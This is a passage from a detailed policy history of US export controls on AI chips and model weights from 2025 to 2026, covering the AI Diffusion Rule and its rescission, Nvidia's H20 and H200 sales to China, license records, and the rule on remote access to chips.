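The presumption of denial was less durable. From January 2026, BIS kept it only for chips more powerful than the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Estevez and several former colleagues had met at Stanford after leaving office to review their work on AI, and had listed Trump loosening the controls among the greatest risks.

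## The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 let most countries buy unlimited numbers of AI chips. By late 2024, officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses for chip exports worldwide and put the first US control on AI model weights, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

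### Quotas for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required companies to get a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. How easily a buyer could avoid this requirement depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. Buyers from 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, needed no license if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders. BIS continued to presume denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Buyers from everywhere else got quotas.

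BIS expressed the quotas in TPP. Dividing by the H100's figure of about 15,800 gives the number of chips:

| Who could buy in a country with quotas | Limit in TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer, without a license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All buyers with ordinary licenses, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
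| One data-center company that BIS had approved in advance, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A data-center company had to meet American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening to win advance approval. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could apply for a single approval covering most of the world. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

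The limit for an approved company grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS calculated it to keep such a company's chips about 12 months behind what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. BIS set no limits for later years and planned an annual review with State, Defense and Energy. The departments would therefore have had to argue over a new limit every year, and a similar argument had taken them months in 2023.

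### A license for weights

BIS gave model weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091. The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take just under four months to reach the threshold. A buyer with 1,700 would need almost two years.

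BIS based the control on training compute because it correlates with a model's abilities and because developers budget for it before they begin training. It acknowledged that better measures might appear. It also thought a control on weaker models would be pointless, since their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable models.

BIS presumed it would deny a license to any buyer outside the United States and its 18 partners. It reasoned that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, the same copying problem that had undermined the encryption controls. Companies from the United States and the partner countries could store weights in most of the world if they met security standards. An American developer could keep its model in a secure data center in Brazil, but it needed a license to give the weights to a Brazilian company.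 Brazilians could still use the model over the internet.

The control also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. Since nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, this covered most of the world's leading closed models. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), doubted that foreign developers would know about the requirement or comply with it.

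BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and judged that, for the time being, their value to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risk. A developer could also add a modest amount of training to a published model without a license for the result.

The rule also exempted closed models that were no more capable than the best published one. For example, if someone published a model as good as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer be controlled, since a thief could download a better one for free. This was sensible, but it meant that any foreign developer, including a Chinese one, could narrow the American control by publishing a good enough model.

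### A long study and a late rule

BIS wrote that it had spent the past year studying the question with Defense, Energy, State and the intelligence agencies. No department is on record as objecting, so the rule had interagency consensus in at least that weak sense, though what each department recommended is not public. The Wire China described the rule as "rushed out". Both accounts may be right, because an administration about to leave office can study a question for a year and still hurry to finish the rule.

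The public had no formal chance to comment in advance, but companies knew the rule was coming. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it without success, Fortune (2025) reported, citing The New York Times. On 5 January Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, attacked what was evidently a near-final draft, according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025).

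BIS then gave the public 120 days to comment and set 15 May as the compliance date for most companies. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the rule at the Defense Department, understood that officials had lengthened the comment period because of industry's concerns. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that she hoped the next administration would take "full advantage" of the comment period. In effect, Biden's officials left Trump's to decide whether to apply the rule, because the compliance date fell almost four months into Trump's term.

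Gibson Dunn still told its clients on 30 January to prepare for the rule. The firm expected the new administration to keep a significant part of it, because the rule came from a broad and sustained interagency effort against threats that the election had not changed. That prediction proved wrong in less than four months.

### Who objected

Nvidia, which earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, accused the administration of drafting a "regulatory morass" in secret. Glueck predicted that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a final text that barely restricted sales to 18 of the richest markets. An unnamed senior official replied that the rule would speed up data-center construction by ending long waits for licenses on small orders. That was true for buyers in countries such as Saudi Arabia, who already needed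 licenses, but the quotas were a new restriction for buyers in Poland, who had not.

Poland was one of 17 European Union members under quotas, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Some members of the Parliament argued that putting quotas on only some EU countries split the single market. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the two senior European commissioners called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and looked forward to discussing the matter with the next administration. The Polish research institute PISM warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that leading foreign companies might find it harder to build data centers in Poland. Mexico, Switzerland and Israel were also under quotas.

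Gibson Dunn gave a different explanation for the grouping, which was that Washington put friendly countries under quotas because it thought their governments lacked adequate controls of their own on advanced chips, not because it doubted their loyalty. A government could double its country's quota by giving security assurances. The European complaint is still understandable, because goods move freely within the EU and an American rule that treated a buyer in Warsaw differently from one in Berlin was bound to cause trouble.

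President Trump's advisers shared the rule's aim of keeping chips from China. In May 2025 David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy at the White House, wrote that the rule "must go" because it obstructed legitimate sales to the rest of the world. He still wanted aggressive action against smuggling and was willing to impose "reasonable security conditions" on foreign buyers. Horowitz described a similar dilemma, in which selling more American chips abroad would let more leak to China, but tight limits might leave a gap for Chinese suppliers to fill. Trump's officials worried less than Biden's about leaks and more about Chinese suppliers filling that gap.

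### Eighteen months on the books

On 13 May 2025, five days after Sacks's post, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that Commerce had told BIS staff not to enforce the rule and planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement later. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The public comment period had two days left, and BIS received 67 comments in all, about a quarter as many as it received on intrusion software in 2015.

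Commerce tightened its policy toward China on the same day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's chip quotas for other countries, warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. But Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) pointed out that Commerce's actions did not address some other parts of the rule, including the control on model weights.

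The replacement took much longer than Commerce had suggested. In late February 2026 the department sent a draft to the White House's Office of Management and Budget for review by other agencies. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reported that this was BIS's sixth draft and ran to 129 pages. At that length, it did not seem "much simpler" than the 168-page original. The draft would again have required foreign buyers to get licenses, and someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0".

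A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. Another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to sign a draft before it could leave the department. Freifeld of Reuters, who had seen a document describing the plan, reported that foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, officials were considering whether to require security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centers.

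Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official thought the reason was probably disagreement within the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. If so, the administration agreed on getting rid of the rule but not on what should replace it. Axios reported that Trump also treated chip exports as a bargaining tool. Fixed rules would have left him less to bargain with.

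### The Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia

Exporters still could not tell whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule. The rule had moved that requirement only for the most powerful chips. A seller who thought the moved part had lapsed could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license for weaker chips but not for the most powerful ones.

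On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance stating that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS explained that it had stopped enforcing only the "new" requirements in the Diffusion Rule, and that this one was older than the rule. It was therefore enforcing a single paragraph against Chinese-owned buyers but not against anyone else.

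That is a reasonable reading of what BIS meant, but BIS took more than a year to say so. Bloomberg reported that officials argued about whether the administration had accidentally created a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Nobody has published a count of any such shipments. BIS told legitimate data-center operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice, so it may have expected to find that sellers had shipped some of them without a license. On 17 June it had to issue another clarification, saying that the guidance covered not only the chips but also servers containing them (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026)).

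### What BIS deleted and kept

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the regulation that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster listed what it removed and what survived:

| Provision | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| License to send the most powerful chips to any country, and the quotas that went with it | Deleted |
| Several license exceptions created by the rule | Deleted |
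| 4E091, the control on model weights | Deleted |
| License exception for companies that make or store chips abroad | Kept |
| Foreign direct product rule for AI chips, extended to every destination | Kept |

The extension of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips matters most. Before 2025, that rule covered foreign-made chips going to certain countries of concern, and the Diffusion Rule extended it to chips going anywhere. In November 2026, BIS began to require licenses for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where it saw a high risk of smuggling. Without the extension, BIS would have had trouble applying those requirements to chips made in Taiwan.

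### Late timing, few friends or the wrong rule

Timing clearly made the rule easier to drop. No company had yet applied for a license under it or built a data center to its standards, so nobody stood to lose from repeal. Trump's officials could also drop it without admitting that anything had gone wrong on their watch. But timing does not fully explain the outcome. BIS issued new controls on chipmaking machines in December 2024, seven weeks before the inauguration, and the new administration did not drop the controls on such machines. The worldwide foreign direct product rule came out on the same day as the quotas and survived. The March 2026 draft failed even though almost three years of Trump's term remained.

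The Diffusion Rule had little support outside the executive branch compared with the 2022 China controls, which both parties in Congress had welcomed. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called it a "heavy-handed restriction" (DigiTimes (2025)), and no statute specifically protected it. Industry opposition explains less of the rule's fate, because Nvidia had fought the earlier chip rules just as hard and lost. Unlike those rules, this one also drew opposition from friendly governments, whose companies would now need American permission to buy chips. These governments objected to the quotas, so the rule's lack of support is hard to separate from its content.

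The rule's content best explains which parts lasted. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argued that the rule's goals fit Trump's "America First" policy neatly but that its design was highly interventionist, with limits that defied market logic in some cases and might soon be out of date. The government mainly dropped the parts that rationed chips to countries other than China, and kept those that helped BIS enforce its China controls or spared manufacturers paperwork. When Trump's own BIS proposed worldwide licensing again, the White House objected again. Export officials in two administrations came up with similar schemes, which suggests that smuggling through third countries was a real problem, but the White House did not want to solve it this way.

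Biden's officials had agreed across departments on how to handle the trade-off between preventing smuggling and allowing sales, but their agreement did not bind their successors, who weighed the two differently. Congress could have bound them with a statute, as it had done with satellites.

The control on model weights seems to have been dropped because BIS had put it in the same regulation as the chip quotas. The complaints from Nvidia, Oracle, the EU and Sacks were mostly about chips. If BIS had issued the weights control separately, its opponents would at least have had to argue against it.

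### What protects American model weights now

No entry on the control list now covers a model's weights as such, however much computing power went into training it. An American developer can store them in a data center in Brazil without meeting any BIS security standard. The Diffusion Rule's standards for storing weights abroad would have applied from 15 January 2026.

Some general export rules still apply. American companies may need a license even for unlisted technology if they know that the buyer is on the Entity List or will use it in a weapons program. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS also warned in May 2025 that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training, on behalf of Chinese parties, models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken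 no export rule. The warning could deter a cloud company from helping to train such a model, but it does little to protect weights that already exist.

Apart from the chip controls, which hamper thieves who lack their own servers, protection of model weights depends mainly on developers, who keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons, and on ordinary laws against theft. 4E091 would have kept developers from lawfully sending weights to places where they were easier to steal, but it would not have stopped thieves, who would have ignored its license requirement.

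## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chip sales to China by presidential decision, 2025 to 2026

While the Trump administration was scrapping chip quotas for friendly countries, it was deciding what Nvidia could sell to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 thresholds. By December it was willing to license the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. President Trump decided to allow sales of both chips after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed to him directly, and the departments were left to work out the terms.

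### The H20, from ban to revenue share

In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter saying that the company needed a license to send the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. BIS soon added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Because BIS imposed the control by letter, the public learned of it when Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders.

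Huang spent months trying to reverse the decision. According to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, he met Trump in the Oval Office, got to know other officials there and, hoping to talk to Trump again, went to a dinner where a seat cost $1 million. He told Trump that the H20 was inferior to Nvidia's best chips and that keeping Nvidia out of China helped its Chinese competitors. He also agreed to spend $500 billion making chips in the United States.

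In mid-July Nvidia announced that it was applying for licenses and that the government had assured it they would be granted. The government thus promised approval before the other departments could review the applications. On 16 July Huang told reporters in Beijing that he expected the first licenses soon, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Boss Expects US to Move Fast on First H20 China Licenses* (2025).

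In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and its American rival AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down. The deal was legally doubtful because the 2018 Act forbids the government to charge a fee for a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies with the best grounds to sue had agreed to it. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government still had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

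Chinese regulators then undermined the deal that month by steering state-backed buyers away from the H20, and customers canceled many contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*.

### Controls to trade away

The White House said it had relaxed its restrictions partly because China had eased limits on exports of rare-earth magnets, which American arms and car makers need. The administration used two other controls in the same negotiations.

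In late May 2025 BIS notified the main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, by letter that they needed licenses to sell to China. Engineers cannot design a modern chip without such software, and China has few good substitutes. In early July, after the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed on a trade framework, BIS withdrew the requirement, which had lasted less than six weeks.

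The second control was the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. It extended the Entity List's license requirements to any company at least half owned by listed companies, closing the gap that SenseTime and others had used. China responded in October with much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce at the end of that month, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November.

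The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027. China matched the extension. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China would keep its export ban on 16 American organizations suspended for another two months, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported the same extension for a separate blacklist. Chinese officials tied both decisions to trade talks held in New York and Washington in September. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the American extension as part of the truce.

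A government that adopts a control to trade it away doesn't want it to last, so the software ban is poor evidence about durability. The Affiliates Rule is different because it fixed a real weakness in the Entity List. While the suspension lasts, a listed company can again buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Removing a single company from the list requires a unanimous committee vote, but BIS suspended the rule for the subsidiaries of every listed company through a regulation signed by its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler.

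### The H200 decision

Nvidia next asked to sell China a cut-down version of Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H200. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked the request in autumn 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Trump approves Nvidia H200 chip sales to China* (2025). A determined cabinet member could evidently still stop a sale, but Rubio was also the national security adviser, which gave him better access to the president than most cabinet members had.

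Allowing sales of the H200 to China was a compromise. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the talks, who said officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei, and took the views of Washington's China hawks into account. Huang met Trump on 3 December. Five days later, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25 percent surcharge (Albergotti, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2025). Other American chipmakers could have the same terms.

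BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. The new case-by-case review covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if American customers could already buy them. The H200 falls well below the TPP limit, while AMD's MI325X, which Trump had also cleared, reaches about 20,900. BIS set this limit just high enough to include AMD's chip, whereas in 2022 it had set its threshold just low enough to catch Nvidia's A100.

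To get case-by-case review, a seller had to show that its sales to China would not reduce supply for American customers, and China could receive at most half as much of a product's computing power as American buyers. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Only exports from the United States qualified. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applied to the same chips if a seller shipped them to China from another country or moved them within China.

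### How the 25 percent works

The last condition helps to explain how the government collects its money. Nvidia could ship its chips straight from TSMC's plants in Taiwan to China, but the January rule makes that route almost unusable, so the company brings them to the United States for testing and then exports them. On 14 January, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

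The US government collects a 25 percent tariff when an H200 arrives in the United States on its way to China, or $6,250 on a chip worth $25,000. Because the tariff applies to imports, it avoids the laws against export taxes and license fees, which the 15 percent deal did not. It also gives the government a financial interest in issuing licenses. At $25,000 per chip, the chips BIS had approved by May 2026 would bring in about $5.5 billion in tariffs if they all shipped, more than 25 times BIS's annual budget.

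### The case for selling, and Beijing's answer

Nvidia mainly argued that selling China somewhat older chips is good for American security. Chinese companies that can buy from Nvidia, it said, have less reason to buy from Huawei, which slows the development of Chinese alternatives and keeps China dependent on an American supplier. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of this, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

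Trump also said the sales would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers," according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a BIS press release that controls should change with technology and that these sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), and Trump had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance.

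FDD (2026), a Washington research group that favors a hard line on China, answered that the H200 was far more advanced than any competing Chinese chip. Both claims about Huawei can be true, because a company can build a strong system out of weak chips by linking more of them and using more electricity. The number of chips then matters most, and Chinese factories had struggled to make enough. Hundreds of thousands of H200s would relieve that shortage, which weakens the comparison with Huawei's systems as an argument for selling.

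The dependence argument assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent. In December 2025 Huang told reporters he wasn't sure Beijing would accept the H200 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025). By July 2026 the Chinese government was reportedly allowing some firms to buy the chip, including Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek. But in November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back approvals, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

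Beijing's caution supports half of Nvidia's argument, since Chinese officials would be unlikely to ration American chips unless they expected them to take customers from Chinese suppliers. An executive at the cloud company SuperCloud also told Tom's Hardware that leading Chinese AI models still depended on Nvidia for training. But by rationing purchases, Beijing can allow enough imports to fill China's chip shortage while keeping customers for Huawei. In that case, American sales help China's AI companies now and do little to slow its chipmakers.

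### Fewer people to review the licenses

The NSC directorate behind the chip rules closed in 2025, and BIS lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), one former official compared the result to "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." The magazine reported that export controls had become secondary to trade negotiations and that tens of thousands of license applications were stuck. At its 2023 pace, BIS would probably have needed most of a year to process them.

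The staff losses made the controls stricter for some exporters, because companies can't ship if their license applications go unanswered. They also made access to the president more valuable, and few companies had as much of it as Nvidia. According to Legis1, by July 2026 the administration was asking Congress to increase BIS's budget by $215 million, and Kessler called the enforcement unit overburdened at a hearing. Members of both parties complained at the hearing that additions to the Entity List had stalled.

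### 879,868 chips on paper

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records that the law normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts the approved total at 879,868.

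The records run from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the larger buyers, which account for about two-thirds of the total:

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | From Nvidia | From AMD |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
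| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

The figure 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that BIS set a limit for each seller and buyer. If the approved chips were all H200s or MI325Xs, they had at least 17 times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all ordinary licensed buyers in a country like Poland through 2027.

In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD received 31 percent of the approvals, but the records don't show that any of the chips had been shipped. The Pentagon also listed some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses. It added Alibaba in June 2026, and without Alibaba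 the share falls to at most 22 percent. Commerce replied that its January rule set significant extra security requirements for applicants.

BIS had marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated 11 May. Negotiations over conditions caused some of the delay. *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that in late January the administration was ready to license sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the administration's terms for checking who would use the chips. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July that the quantity shipped was still "trivial". Reuters later learned that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the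 company had stopped selling these licensed chips to China.

The licenses themselves did little to limit sales in 2026. The terms attached to them and the decisions of Beijing and Nvidia had more effect, and Beijing and Nvidia could change course without consulting Washington.

### Approvals over objections

In the same week, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. Three people described the pressure, and two of them said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. They were speaking of recent months, so some of these approvals may have come after those in the House records.

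Whether Kessler broke any rule depends on whether the staff sent the disputes to the Operating Committee. If they did, and its chair overruled the other departments, Kessler was using a power Commerce has had for three decades, though he was also undermining the idea that the chair decides like a judge. If they issued licenses without doing so, they ignored the 1995 order. It is unclear which happened, or whether any department appealed.

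The formal process gave the other departments very different powers at each stage:

| Step | How the government took it | What the other departments could formally do |
|---|---|---|
| H20 license requirement, April 2025 | Letter from BIS | No vote |
| Promise of H20 licenses, July 2025 | Assurance to Nvidia | Nothing until Nvidia applied |
| 15 percent share, August 2025 | Deal between Trump and the companies | Nothing |
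| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | Regulation | Give advice |
| H200 announcement, December 2025 | Social media post | Nothing |
| Case-by-case review, January 2026 | Regulation | Give advice |
| Each H200 license | BIS decision | Object, then appeal as far as the president |

Only the last step let other departments stop anything. Appealing the policy as a whole would have been pointless, since the appeal would have ended with the president who had announced it. But Trump had approved sales to unnamed "approved customers" and had not publicly decided that Tencent should get 150,000 chips. If State, Defense and Energy had all opposed that license, their assistant secretaries could have outvoted Commerce at ACEP. Commerce would then have had to appeal, and Trump might eventually have had to approve the sale by name.

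A department could also have used an objection to bargain for stricter conditions or fewer chips. The ByteDance dispute suggests that conditions could delay a sale. But a political appointee must sign an appeal, and would have been resisting a policy the president had just announced. By late 2025, many of the people best placed to argue over such details had left.

### A department that would not act

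The formal process also has no remedy when Commerce refuses to impose a control that the other agencies want. Caputo and Curi reported that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick and Kessler stalled. The main target was Megaspeed, a company at the center of suspected smuggling. By November it was also at the center of a scandal over Huang's relationship with one of its employees, whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Huang had left Nvidia by mid-November.

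On 5 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Rubio and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Lutnick in the Situation Room and sided against him. Lutnick seemed to agree, then said he needed to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but six days later Commerce had not acted.

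The story rests on six unnamed sources, who had reason to blame Lutnick, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. It does fit one public record, BIS's notice extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which the government had filed at 4:15 that afternoon. Commerce was therefore still protecting the truce with China while the rest of the cabinet was pressing for action.

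If the account is right, the official who controlled the rule-writing office could delay four cabinet members for six months even though they agreed with one another and with the president. Commerce has no veto here under veto-player theory, because Trump could have dismissed Lutnick at any time, but a president has to notice a delay before he can do anything about it.

The White House eventually bypassed Commerce. On 15 November BIS announced the rule on remote access to chips, which it credited to the Treasury and the NSC. Bessent had no similar objection to the licensed sales. Within a week, after Mast had released the records, Bessent said Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

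## The remote-access rule and the chip bills in Congress, 2026

A Chinese company that cannot get a license for Nvidia's best chips can buy smuggled ones or rent time on chips in a foreign data center. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was mostly legal until a new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had also agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense act, which would remove parts of the controls from BIS's authority.

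### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a country where the sale is legal. The company declares that it will use them locally, then sends them on to China. Singapore's government confirmed in November that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and might have moved on from there, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Malaysia said it was also investigating re-exports.

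Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, about a sixth of the number BIS licensed on paper between December 2025 and May 2026. Prosecutors catch only some of the trade. In December 2025, on the same day Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

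Renting chips abroad is simpler than bringing them into China. Engineers in Beijing can log in to servers in Malaysia, train a model and download the weights, while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Few people then thought of rented computing power as a strategic good. Megaspeed built a business renting it to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia.

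Washington has more control over rented chips than over smuggled ones, because an operator can cut off a customer, while a smuggled chip keeps working until it wears out. A customer that is cut off still keeps any model it has already trained.

### What now needs a license

BIS requires a license for the chips if the seller knows that they are going to a foreign data center that will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS did not overturn its 2009 opinion, and it still does not regulate the rental of that computing power.

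Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

Suppose a Japanese company orders 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Shanghai. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the seller needs a license, apparently for the whole order. If the company planned to rent the firm only 700, the seller would not need one. Fewer chips would reach the limit if they were more powerful.

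The threshold is fairly strict. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries import more than twice as much computing power every year without a license. A company running 760 H200s at full speed would need more than four years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. It could still train smaller models or run finished ones for many users.

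An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several "linked data centers", because BIS counts them together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. BIS counts unconnected data centers separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of five unrelated operators without triggering the requirement. The company would have difficulty training one large model across those chips, but it could still use them to answer users' questions.

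The rule also requires a data center's operator to get a license for a change of use if it bought its chips for local customers and later begins to provide that much computing power to Chinese ones. Data centers that were already doing so must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable". The operators had relied on BIS's published view that cloud services were outside its rules, and they may argue that BIS cannot penalize them for doing so.

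BIS decides these applications case by case, but it still presumes denial of licenses to sell China any chip more powerful than the H200. At least on paper, a Chinese company therefore now has a better chance of renting Nvidia's best chips abroad than of buying them.

### Five countries and two exemptions

BIS added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who the buyer's customers are, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files certain reports. An American cloud company can keep adding chips to its Malaysian data centers without this license, though the data-center rule still applies if it rents out enough of that capacity to Chinese companies. A Malaysian competitor has to wait for a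 license from BIS, whose licensing staff is depleted.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio held both posts in 2025. The provision does not require the Commerce Secretary to consult the Defense or Energy Department.

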